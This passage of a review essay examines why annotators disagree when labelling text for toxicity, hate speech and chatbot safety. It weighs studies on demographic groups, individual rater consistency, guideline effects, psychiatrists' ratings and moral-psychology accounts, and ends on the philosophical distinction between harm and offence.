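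The table gives some of the results as F1 scores, which balance missed labels against false ones. A perfect score is 100.

| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

The differences were not statistically significant for these or any other groups. But the model had already learned from about 17 labels by each person, so the experiment tested only whether group membership improves predictions based on a person's own labels. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that membership can still provide a base rate for predicting the labels of someone the model has no labels from.

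In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) dispute the negative result. They argue that about twenty labels per person are too few to train a separate layer for each rater, and that single attributes are too coarse. Using the same survey, they gave their model each rater's education, politics, age, gender and other attributes together. Its F1 score for toxic labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with separate layers.

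But such a detailed profile can come close to identifying one person. By the paper's counts, about two thirds of the raters in the toxicity test also appeared in the training data, so the model may have learned the habits of particular people through their profiles. The paper's comparison doesn't check for this by shuffling whole profiles among raters. If the profiles served only to identify raters, the model would perform equally well after the swap. The gains also depend on the software that encodes the text. On a second dataset, of hate speech, adding demographics raised the score from 0.415 to 0.725 with one encoder but only from 0.702 to 0.710 with another.

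### Agreement within and across groups

Instead of predicting labels, researchers can check whether members of a group agree with one another more than with everyone else. GRASP, the framework behind the index that Rastogi and colleagues used for images, does this in four steps:

1. Calculate alpha over pairs of raters within the group.
2. Calculate a matching coefficient over pairs with one member inside the group and one outside.
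3. Divide agreement within the group by agreement across its boundary. A result above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.
4. Deal the raters' demographic profiles out again at random, leaving the labels where they are, and repeat the calculation many times. The real result is significant if few of the random ones are as extreme.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, applied the method to the smaller DICES set of chatbot conversations.

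| Group | Agreement within | Agreement across | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White raters | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Age and gender made no significant difference by themselves. White women and Asian women each agreed more with people outside their own group than with people in it, which makes it hard to speak of a White or an Asian standard of safety. Only the index for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute White men's cohesion to a strong preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". White men could have that preference because they have a high threshold for calling a reply unsafe, even if they have no distinctive view of what makes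 one unsafe.

Even in the most cohesive group, Latine women, agreement was only 0.238, well below the roughly 0.40 expected if raters shared a standard but were inconsistent 25 per cent of the time. Unless these raters were much less consistent than that, carelessness alone does not explain their disagreement. The index does not show this because it is a ratio. In the 21-country data, it reached 2.2 for people over 50 in the Sinosphere because 0.137 is a little over twice 0.061, although both figures are close to chance.

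Even political groups, which people choose partly for their values, do not always agree more among themselves than with others. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, applied GRASP to ratings of YouTube comments about American cable news. Democrats agreed more with each other (0.176) than with everyone else (0.148), but Republicans agreed slightly less with each other (0.139) than with everyone else (0.154). The pattern was the same in a sample of Kumar and colleagues' comments, with 0.283 against 0.258 for Democrats and 0.185 against 0.237 for Republicans.

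When the parties were split by gender, Republican women had an index above 1 in both datasets, and Republican men had an index of about 0.7. The index for Democratic men was 1.15 in one dataset and 0.64 in the other. A party label evidently doesn't identify people who are offended by the same things, even when the comments are about politics.

### Polarisation that no recorded group explains

Some comments split raters into opposing camps that may be unrelated to the categories on a questionnaire. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tested whether any grouping of raters, recorded or not, could explain these splits. They used a polarisation index that is 0 when the ratings have a single peak and 1 when they have two equal, separate peaks. For each comment, they looked for a group of at least three raters whose ratings had no second peak. Where no such group existed,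 they called the remaining polarisation "inherent".

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos always found one in the DICES conversations, which have 70 or more raters each. They sometimes found none in Kumar and colleagues' data and a smaller hate speech dataset, which have about five raters per comment. They suggest that five raters may include nobody from the relevant group, and add that the DICES conversations are less polarised.

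A simpler explanation is arithmetic. If five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three of them will leave a gap in the ratings and therefore a second peak. With 70 raters and three possible answers, at least three must give the same answer, so the search will always succeed. The test shows that five ratings are too few to explain a split, but not whether larger datasets contain camps with a real basis.

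The paper's other test is more informative about recorded groups. It compares polarisation within a group to polarisation within random groups of the same size, and it gave significant results for ethnicity in three of the four datasets and for gender in two. The effects were mostly small and did not always have the same sign. On a scale from −1 to 1, the figure for African American raters was −0.043 in one DICES set and 0.091 in the other. The meaning of the sign is also unclear, because a positive figure means under the paper's formula that a group is more divided than a random one, but the paper's explanation treats it as evidence of disagreement with outsiders.

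Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also warn against pooling ratings from different comments. If women object to one comment and men to another, each comment clearly divides raters by gender, but pooling the two comments makes women's and men's ratings look the same. Better estimates therefore require more raters per comment, although adding raters beyond about 20 helps little.

### A hundred people and 150 requests

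Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, collected enough ratings from each person to study individuals as well as groups. For each of 5,692 requests to an AI system, they had a language model write eleven versions ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One was a question about which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

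A hundred people in the United States rated every prompt for potential harm, assuming the AI system would give a helpful and accurate answer. The scale ran from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children across borders). The raters also gave ten demographic facts about themselves and completed questionnaires on values, moral concerns, empathy and other matters. Li and colleagues then tested how well these traits and the content of the prompts explained the ratings.

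| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits, including combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompts | 27.3% |
| Raters' traits and features of the prompts | 30.7% |

Each row comes from a separate regression, so the figures do not add up to a single total. People who had more experience of toxicity online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Sexual orientation and the importance of religion, the strongest predictors in Kumar and colleagues' survey, had no significant effect by themselves. Some traits changed how much particular content affected ratings. Prompts involving harm to children raised the ratings of White, straight and liberal participants more than those of others, but the coefficients were only about 0.03 of a standard deviation.

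Li and colleagues reply that the design limits how much of the variation traits can explain, because most of it arises between prompts rather than between people. This is a fair point, since 150 equally borderline prompts would have differed less from one another, and traits would then have explained a larger share of the total variation.

Li and colleagues' best model of the prompt text, built on a language model's internal activations, explained 39.1 per cent of the variance. Traits explain roughly 4 per cent of the remaining variance, or 11 per cent with their combinations. The 11 per cent is probably too high, because the model with combinations used 24 predictors to describe 100 people, and 24 columns of random numbers would on average account for about a quarter of the differences between 100 people's mean ratings.

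A person's ratings were easier to predict from that person's other ratings than from everyone's average ratings. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it received everyone's average ratings instead, the error was 0.254, only slightly lower than the 0.263 with no ratings.

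A person's past answers can't predict random slips, so the improvement of nearly a quarter is good evidence of stable individual differences. Some of the improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale, such as rarely going above 60. The experiment also had no condition in which GPT-4.1 received only a rater's demographic details, so it doesn't directly measure how much better individual records predict ratings than group membership does.

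### Counting people rather than ratings

Li and colleagues' regressions on traits had no separate baseline for each rater, so they treated one person's 150 ratings as 150 independent pieces of evidence. Homan and colleagues' multilevel model of chatbot ratings did include a baseline for each rater.

Maurer and colleagues show how much individual baselines matter by repeating an earlier analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people rated Reddit comments for offensiveness. The analysis found significant differences by race, age and education, but none remained significant once it included a baseline for each rater. For Black raters, the chance of seeing a gap that large without any real difference rose from 0.004 per cent to 24 per cent.

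The gap barely changed, however, from 0.183 to 0.187 of a point on a five-point scale. The correction shows that 262 people are too few to tell whether the groups differ, however many comments they rate, but it doesn't show that the groups are alike.

In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues examined four datasets with up to 19 rater characteristics and more than 300 text features, such as the number of slurs. They gave each rater and each comment its own baseline and used a statistical method that pushes weak or uncertain effects towards zero. In POPQUORN and a hate speech dataset, no rater characteristic still had an effect by itself after this adjustment, but in the 21-country data the moral concern Care did.

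Maurer and colleagues analysed three subsets of Kumar and colleagues' data, and two characteristics remained predictors of toxicity ratings in all three: whether raters were fine with seeing a comment and whether they wanted it removed. This is unsurprising, because both are reactions to the comment more than traits of the rater. Including them may also hide the influence of religion or sexuality. If devout people rate a comment as more toxic because they want it removed, devoutness will explain little once the analysis accounts for their answer about removal.

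Several effects that depended on both the rater and the text did remain. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and in the 21-country data, slurs about prostitution appeared to affect women's ratings more than men's. One would expect such effects if groups applied different standards to particular content.

Group effects are also easy to get wrong. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters in the 21-country data into two halves, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. In the hate speech dataset, Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to slang and misspellings, but this was because of the comments they happened to receive. The method is deliberately cautious and will miss some real effects, so failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one in both halves.

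### Groups defined by values or labelling behaviour

Demographic groups are a poor way to identify rival conceptions of harm, because their members disagree too much for a group's average to be treated as a shared standard. Comparing these groups can still reveal comments on which standards may differ, and demographics matter when a developer chooses a panel of annotators. Groups defined by what people value or how they label might identify rival conceptions better.

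Values are plausibly connected to judgements of harm, and Care is the only general trait that held up in Maurer and colleagues' analysis of the 21-country data. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, also found that personality and age were related to how 170 annotators labelled hate speech. But when Davani and colleagues grouped people by their answers to a values questionnaire, the groups were less cohesive than those based on region.

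Li and colleagues found similar evidence when they had GPT-4.1 write a profile of each person's values from their ratings, then predict further ratings from the profile alone. The error was 0.233, compared with 0.254 using average ratings and 0.196 using the person's own ratings. Either the profiles left out important values, or much of what distinguishes raters is not a value that anyone can easily put into words.

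Past labels therefore look like the most promising basis for groups, but using them risks circularity. People grouped because they gave the same labels will necessarily agree on those comments, just as three matching raters can always be found among 70. A fair test would form the groups from one set of comments and compare their agreement on another set with that of demographic groups of the same size, but none of these studies does this.

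Zhang and Çöltekin come closest to an answer. They used labels to train a map on which raters who agree should lie near each other. In the hate speech data, an average of 63 per cent of a rater's 50 nearest neighbours had the same level of education as the rater, compared with 24 per cent expected by chance. But Zhang and Çöltekin calculated each rater's position from their demographic profile, so raters with similar profiles would tend to lie close together whatever labels they gave.

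The evidence is stronger for stable individual outlooks than for group standards. It doesn't show whether those outlooks fall into a few types, which might count as rival conceptions of harm, or vary by degrees from person to person. If there are types, each probably includes people from different demographic groups, so some LGBTQ+ raters would judge the parade comment by the same standard as some devout raters.

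## What causes annotators to give the same text different labels

Stable differences between individuals explain more disagreement than group membership does, but these differences do not necessarily reflect different conceptions of harm. A rater may also label consistently because they always misunderstand the instructions in the same way or are hard to shock. Researchers need to know why labels split before they can treat the split as evidence of rival conceptions, because at least five causes can produce the same pattern.

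### Five explanations of one split

Suppose again that Ana flags the parade comment and Ben doesn't, and that both can see the thread. The table lists five possible reasons and the evidence that would point to each.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the task | The instructions ask about the comment alone, but Ana judges the whole thread, in which someone else uses a slur | Ana changes her label when a supervisor repeats the instructions |
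| Unclear rules | The rules cover attacks on a group, and Ana and Ben guess differently whether "you people" refers to one | A new line in the rules settles this comment and others like it |
| Threshold difference | Both find the comment mildly contemptuous, but Ben flags only severe contempt | Ana and Ben rank a set of comments in the same order |
| Different beliefs about consequences or vulnerability | Both flag only what drives people out, but Ana thinks local gay readers are close to leaving and Ben thinks they are secure | One of them changes their label on learning how many readers left |
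| Different values | Both expect some readers to feel slighted and nobody to leave, but only Ana counts the slight as a harm | The split survives clear rules and agreed facts, and their rankings differ |

Only the last row is a clear case of rival conceptions of harm. People who differ only in threshold do apply different standards, but they agree on what makes a comment worse. The evidence for a difference in values comes largely from eliminating the other causes, so wrongly ruling one out will make values look more important than they are. Several causes can also affect the same comment.

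Most datasets lack the evidence in the right-hand column. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and identifies only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required them to. Such a record would help separate the first two causes from the others. If Ana and Ben cite the same rule for opposite labels, for example, the rule's wording is a likely cause.

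### What detailed rules remove

If misunderstandings and vague rules cause most disagreement, better instructions should remove it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested the effect of instructions in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They distinguished descriptive annotation, which surveys annotators' own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief specified in guidelines. Three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows how often pairs of annotators in each group agreed, along with Fleiss's kappa, which, unlike Cohen's, allows for more than two raters.

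| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines cut disagreement between pairs of annotators from about 26 per cent of posts to about 6 per cent. If people make careless mistakes about as often with guidelines as without them, those mistakes explain at most 6 of the 26 percentage points. Annotators also contradict themselves about 25 per cent of the time, and this may therefore be due more to unsettled views than to carelessness. Someone with no firm idea of what "hateful" means can read a post carefully twice and label it differently each time.

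The short definition made no detectable difference. The two groups without detailed guidelines showed no systematic difference in which posts their members disagreed about, so people who received the definition probably kept using their own judgement.

Röttger and colleagues interpret the first group's low agreement as a sign that people hold different beliefs about what is hateful. But detailed guidelines clear up ambiguities, fix a threshold and ask people to set their own values aside, so the drop from 26 to 6 per cent doesn't show whether ambiguity, different thresholds or different values had divided the annotators. Asking people who had learned the guidelines what they personally consider hateful would help to separate these explanations. If they disagreed as much as the first group did, ambiguity would be a poor explanation.

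Another way to find errors is to let annotators review each other's answers. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this for Reddit comments in *ToxiREX*. Three annotators read each comment in its thread and answered questions about what it implied, such as whom it targeted and whether it accused them of bad behaviour. For 47 English comments that all three thought implied something toxic, they then corrected their errors and classified the remaining differences. The table shows the number of comments, converted from the published percentages, with each comment listed under its most serious disagreement.

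| Disagreement about what the comment implies | Comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Error only | 3 |
| Different answers that are all correct | 15 |
| Different but defensible interpretations | 17 |
| Other, usually a fundamental disagreement about the interpretation | 10 |

Errors alone explain very few of these differences, but in another 15 cases the annotators did not really disagree. One commenter asked whether an earthquake in Turkey was God's punishment for the country's turn away from secularism. One annotator recorded that harm had come to Muslim Turks, while the others recorded bad behaviour by President Erdoğan or the government, and they all accepted each other's answers. But annotators who can see their colleagues' choices may be too generous in calling them defensible. The exercise also left out comments where people disagreed, as Ana and Ben do, about whether anything toxic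 was implied at all.

The other 27 comments suggest a cause missing from the list of five: people can take the same words to mean different things. If Ana thinks "you people" means gay people and Ben thinks it means the organisers of the march, they are judging different messages. They could have the same rules, threshold, beliefs and values and still give different labels.

### Inferring a rater's rules from the labels

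A rater who keeps making the same mistake leaves a pattern in the labels. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, look for such patterns by learning a short list of if-then rules for each rater. They call these lists Annotator Policy Models, and applied them to the smaller DICES set of chatbot conversations. The method has four steps:

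1. A language model helps to draw up a list of features relevant to safety. Some describe what the user does, and others what the chatbot does, such as changing the subject.
2. A language model marks which of these features each conversation has.
3. An algorithm searches for rules that reproduce one rater's labels. Each rule consists of one feature or several joined by "and". A conversation counts as unsafe if at least one rule applies, and as safe otherwise.
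4. The researchers learn a list from the safety experts' labels in the same way, then look for rules that are on the rater's list but not on the experts'.

Ana's list might include a rule that covers the parade comment, such as "generalises about a group *and* uses a mocking tone", while Ben's list might have none. This method has an advantage over asking Ana and Ben for their reasons, because people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision and may invent a justification afterwards.

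Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on labels from five language models. On questions about drugs and weapons, the learned if-then rules predicted between 71 and 83 per cent of a model's labels for new examples. Accuracy exceeded 80 per cent for only two of the five models, although the paper's summary gives that figure without this limit. The rules also missed between 22 and 53 per cent of the examples that a model had labelled unsafe. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the rules correctly reflected the difference. The paper does not report comparable accuracy for individual human raters.

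The researchers found three patterns among the people who rated the DICES conversations:

- Some raters labelled a conversation unsafe when the *user* wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was safe. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a misreading of the task, which was to judge only the reply.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts accepted such deflections as safe, but the instructions did not clearly settle whether deflection was enough.
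- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue. The experts accepted these replies too, and the instructions were again unclear.

The first pattern does not prove that raters misread the task. Chatbot replies in DICES are often friendly and non-committal, so a rater who thinks a chatbot should never be friendly to someone who expresses hatred would also flag conversations in which the user does so. Conversations in which the chatbot firmly rejects what the user wrote help distinguish the two explanations. A rater who still answers "unsafe" has probably misread the task, while one who switches to "safe" was already judging the reply. Carelessness is another possible explanation, because the analysis describes its data as labels from all 123 raters, including those whom the creators of DICES had removed.

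Oesterling and colleagues also learned rules from the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. A rule found only for millennials marked this conversation as unsafe because it combined a false claim presented as true, a kind and empathetic chatbot, and a change of subject. Another rule covered a reply that suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. That rule was found for college-educated raters but not for those with a high school education or less.

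To check whether such rules matter, the researchers took all the conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe. They then calculated the share that fit the first group's distinctive rules but not the rules common to both groups. This share measures how much of the disagreement the distinctive rules explain. They report that these rules generally captured differences between groups, though less so for White raters. But the paper describes no test on new conversations, and an algorithm that searches hundreds of features can find rules that fit 350 examples partly by chance.

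The features are also less neutral than the method requires. Oesterling and colleagues want them to record only what is in the text, so that any difference between two lists reflects how raters weigh the same facts. But "kind and empathetic" and "manipulative or coordinated misinformation" are judgements, and one language model makes them for every rater. If older raters saw the reply about Mount Everest as a polite brush-off while millennials saw it as encouragement, the method would record their difference in interpretation as a difference in rules.

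Lists of rules are easy to combine because each rule can only make a conversation count as unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the list learned from the majority vote, so that the combined list covers what any group considers harmful. This is a version of the union rule, which flags content if it is harmful under at least one definition in a set. However, the combined list would cover only the objections that the learned rules capture. It would also include mistakes. If most people in a group judged the user's message, for example, that group would contribute a rule for doing so. Nor could adding rules correct a majority that flags too much, as Goyal and colleagues' control raters arguably did with the remark about fearing for gay relatives.

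Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. Different values, different estimates of risk and different experiences could each lead a rater to the same rule. They also warn that unclear rules and different values are hard to separate. Their example is an instruction that a model's outputs should encourage freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. The wording is vague, but anyone making it precise would have to decide whose understanding of freedom or equality to adopt. Similarly, a developer could end the dispute over deflection by adding a sentence to the instructions. Annotators would then agree on the label, though some might still think the sentence permits harmful replies.

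### Thresholds and the line between hateful and offensive

Annotators who apply different thresholds should disagree mainly between neighbouring labels. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for this pattern in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. On 405 of 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6 per cent), the annotators split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

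Raters can split on three pairs of labels, so an even division would put at most a third of the disputed posts in each. The share split between "hateful" and "offensive" was higher, at 42.6 per cent, but in most disputes at least one rater thought the post was normal. Muhumuza and colleagues also show that disagreement was most common for posts whose majority label was "offensive" (67.9 per cent, against 50.5 for "hateful" and 35.5 for "normal"). Some of this is to be expected because "offensive" is the middle category, so raters can depart from it in both directions.

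The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which helps check whether they read carefully. To measure the overlap between two people's highlights, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both chose by the number either chose. If Ana highlights "you people" in the parade comment and Ben highlights "you people always", the overlap is two thirds. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58.2 per cent had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words.

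This overlap makes inattention a less likely explanation for many of the splits. But in a post with one obvious slur, almost everyone will highlight the slur, whatever they think of it. Highlights from people who gave the same label overlapped no more than highlights from people who gave different ones (an average of 0.568 against 0.586, a difference well within chance). People who highlight the same words may therefore differ in their thresholds, their beliefs about what the words will do, or their values. The threshold explanation also assumes that hate is a more severe form of offence, but Cercas Curry and colleagues argue against treating the two as the same kind of thing.

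Muhumuza and colleagues concede that they cannot separate real differences from noise with three raters per post, since a single misreading can produce a two-to-one split. HateXplain also has no demographic information about its raters, so nobody can check whether those who chose "hateful" have anything in common.

They then trained three classifiers. The first learned from majority labels, and the second from soft labels (the share of annotators who chose each label). The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged those outputs to get a prediction.

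| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.801 | 0.579 |
| Soft labels | 0.802 | 0.577 |
| Each annotator's labels | 0.826 | 0.545 |

The third classifier did worst on disputed posts, but this does not show that modelling individuals is unhelpful, because the test counted only the majority label as correct. Predicting dissenting annotators' labels perfectly would have earned no credit. Averaging the 106 outputs also discarded most of what the classifier had learned about individuals, a problem Muhumuza and colleagues recognise. Distinguishing hateful from offensive posts was not especially hard for the classifiers. The one trained on majority labels scored 0.595 on posts that split only between those two labels, slightly better than on disputed posts in general.

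As a remedy, they suggest a graduated scale of harm, such as 1 to 5. Unlike three categories, this scale would also provide evidence of whether annotators rank texts in the same order but set different thresholds for harm.

### Psychiatrists with a shared rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They scored eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm, from 1 to 5. They were well placed to understand the task, because they were experts and had spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings before they started.

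Agreement was nevertheless poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for the eight qualities. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those that might punish behaviour related to ADHD, but the differences between topics were modest. Ratings lay an average of 0.60 points from the mean for replies about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for ADHD.

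Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", a score for how clearly a reply conveyed the chatbot's limitations. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when raters' scores don't depend on the content of the replies. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they disagree on all of them, while two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would differ only about half the time. Alpha is then 1 − 1/0.5, or −1.

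The actual ratings were close to this. The strictest psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 92 per cent of replies a 2 for boundaries, while Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Jafari and colleagues point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96 per cent of cases, but C gave a 2 almost regardless of A's score. Based on these numbers alone, A and C could have differed only in their thresholds.

Interviews after the ratings suggest that A and C were looking for different things. C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, which few replies did. For A, it was enough that a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A reply could meet either requirement without meeting the other. The rubric evidently left room for both, so unclear rules partly explain the disagreement. But C's stricter requirement came from a belief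 about vulnerability. C thought the risk depends on how isolated a user is and whom that user can turn to for advice, which nobody can know. Another psychiatrist, B, remarked that raters have to imagine who will receive a reply and may imagine different people.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from three coherent clinical philosophies, centred respectively on avoiding harm, keeping the user engaged and cultural context. The interviews support this, but explanations given afterwards may be rationalisations, as Oesterling and colleagues warn. Each philosophy was also represented by only one psychiatrist, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the person. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the study cannot show how consistent each one was.

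The paper is also unclear about what C thought of the replies. It states in one place that 5 is the best score for every quality, and in another that higher harm scores mean more harm. C's average harm scores were between 4.7 and 4.8, so C considered the replies almost harmless by the first description and very dangerous by the second. Only the second fits the paper's account of C as the psychiatrist who saw the most potential harm.

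The study shows that expertise and a shared rubric do not guarantee agreement. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines brought ordinary annotators close to consensus, perhaps because those rules left less to individual judgment. A criterion such as "clarity" about a chatbot's limitations leaves each rater to decide what counts as clear.

### Different victims or different values

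Ana and Ben's disagreement over how secure gay readers are resembles a long-running dispute in moral psychology. Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, holds that people have several kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five. On this view, a devout rater may flag a blasphemous comment because it defiles something sacred, whether or not anyone suffers.

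The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that all moral judgement is about harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray define harm as the intuitive perception, which comes in degrees, that an intentional agent has damaged a vulnerable victim. They argue that people condemn an act in proportion to how harmful it seems, how far it breaks a norm, and how bad it makes them feel. The theory allows for a variety of values but denies that they have separate mental foundations.

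If everyone judges by harm, something else must explain why liberals and conservatives disagree. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026), which Gray co-wrote, proposes that the two groups make different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable. In twelve studies, these assumptions predicted moral judgements and charitable behaviour, and usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations did. According to a summary by the University at Buffalo (2026), liberals see the environment and minority groups as much more vulnerable than powerful people or religious symbols, while conservatives see all four as equally vulnerable.

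On this account, a liberal rater reading the parade comment would picture gay readers who are easily hurt, while a conservative rater would picture gay readers who can take a joke as well as anyone. Both would condemn the comment if they thought it did serious damage. Their different labels would then be evidence of different beliefs about how easily gay readers are hurt, rather than of different values.

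Such beliefs may not be purely factual. *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, an earlier account of the research by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, treats them as assumptions about how the world is, which are not in themselves moral. That is plausible for a belief about whether gay readers in a particular town are likely to stop commenting, but less plausible for beliefs about the Bible or a four-week-old fetus, two of the cases the researchers discuss. People who know the same facts about a fetus can disagree about whether anyone can wrong it, and that looks like a disagreement over what counts as a victim. Womick, Kubin and colleagues conclude that moral disagreement reflects "different understandings of harm", which is close to calling these assumptions rival conceptions.

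The direction of cause is also uncertain. Schein and Gray's theory predicts that seeing harm in an act leads people to condemn it, and that condemning an act leads them to see harm in it. A rater who already disapproves of mocking minorities may therefore come to see minorities as fragile. Womick, Kubin and colleagues report that experimentally changing people's assumptions about vulnerability affected their moral evaluations. This is good evidence that such assumptions influence moral evaluations, but it doesn't rule out the reverse.

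Critics have also objected to reducing morality to harm. A reply published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology raises the question of whether such a simple theory is too good to be true. If damage to God or a flag counts as harm whenever someone perceives it that way, it is hard to imagine a moral judgement that would refute the theory. Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues object to moral foundations theory because its questionnaire asks people for moral judgements, so using the scores to explain moral judgements is close to circular. Their own participants all lived in the United States, so it is unclear how well their account applies to disagreements between countries.

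The annotation data do not settle whether Purity is a separate moral foundation. Haidt could cite the link between Purity and regional differences in Davani and colleagues' data as evidence that it is. Gray could reply that the effect was smaller than that of Care, and that people who find an act impure usually also think it harmful.

Some of the apparent link between values and offence may also come from how people fill in questionnaires. When Davani and colleagues grouped raters by moral profile, the cluster that agreed most with all six kinds of moral concern came mostly from India, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. The cluster that agreed least with most of these concerns came largely from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere. People who tend to choose high numbers on any scale would produce both this pattern and the high offensiveness scores from India and the Arab countries.

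An experiment could separate beliefs about vulnerability from values more directly. Researchers could show all the raters the parade comment and tell half of them, truthfully, that several gay readers had recently left the site after similar remarks. If raters like Ben who were told this flagged the comment as often as raters like Ana, their disagreement was mostly about the facts. Any remaining gap would be better evidence of different values than any of the labels collected so far.

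## Whether ratings of toxicity and offence are judgements of harm

Suppose that Ana and Ben agree on the facts, understand the instructions, and still label the parade comment differently because their values differ. Those values may concern good manners rather than harm. People can find a comment disgusting without thinking that it leaves anyone worse off, and many labelling questions don't distinguish between these two judgements.

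### Harm and offence in Mill and Feinberg

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force only to prevent harm to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that this principle lets the state regulate harmful conduct but not conduct that merely offends. Mill did not apply the distinction consistently, because he accepted bans on public indecency, which seem to rest on offence alone.

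The American philosopher Joel Feinberg later defined harm more exactly. According to *Harm* (Cohen, 2018), his definition is that something harms a person, in the sense that matters for Mill's principle, only if it both sets back that person's interests and wrongs them. A sneeze might knock over a very frail person and so set back their interests, but the sneezer has not wronged them. The encyclopedia's example of a wrong without harm is a teenager who takes his parents' car without permission and has no mishap.

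Offence is a disagreeable state of mind, such as shock, disgust or revulsion. Feinberg (1985), in *Offense to others*, held that preventing it is always a relevant reason for a legal ban. But it is a weaker reason than preventing harm, and much depends on how easily people can avoid what offends them.

The parade comment offends gay readers if it only makes them wince, but it sets back an interest of theirs, and arguably wrongs them, if it drives them off a site where they want to discuss local politics. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity therefore combines rudeness, which is a form of offence, with driving people away, which is closer to harm.

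Philosophers also disagree about whether offence is a harm. If harm is the frustration of a desire, then a religious person who is offended by what others do in private is harmed by it, as The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out. Waldron (2012), in *The Harm in Hate Speech*, instead locates harm in attacks on people's dignity, meaning their standing as equal members of society. On this view, defaming a minority harms its members, but a cartoon of a religious leader as a terrorist merely offends believers. A rater who calls the parade comment offensive may therefore also consider it harmful, but researchers could find out only by asking about harm.

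### What labelling questions ask

Some labelling questions leave harm out completely. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), a text is toxic if and only if it explicitly targets other people and is at least mildly aggressive, regardless of what happens to those people. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tied its labels to Twitter's policy on hateful conduct, so annotators could apply them correctly even if they thought the policy was far too strict.

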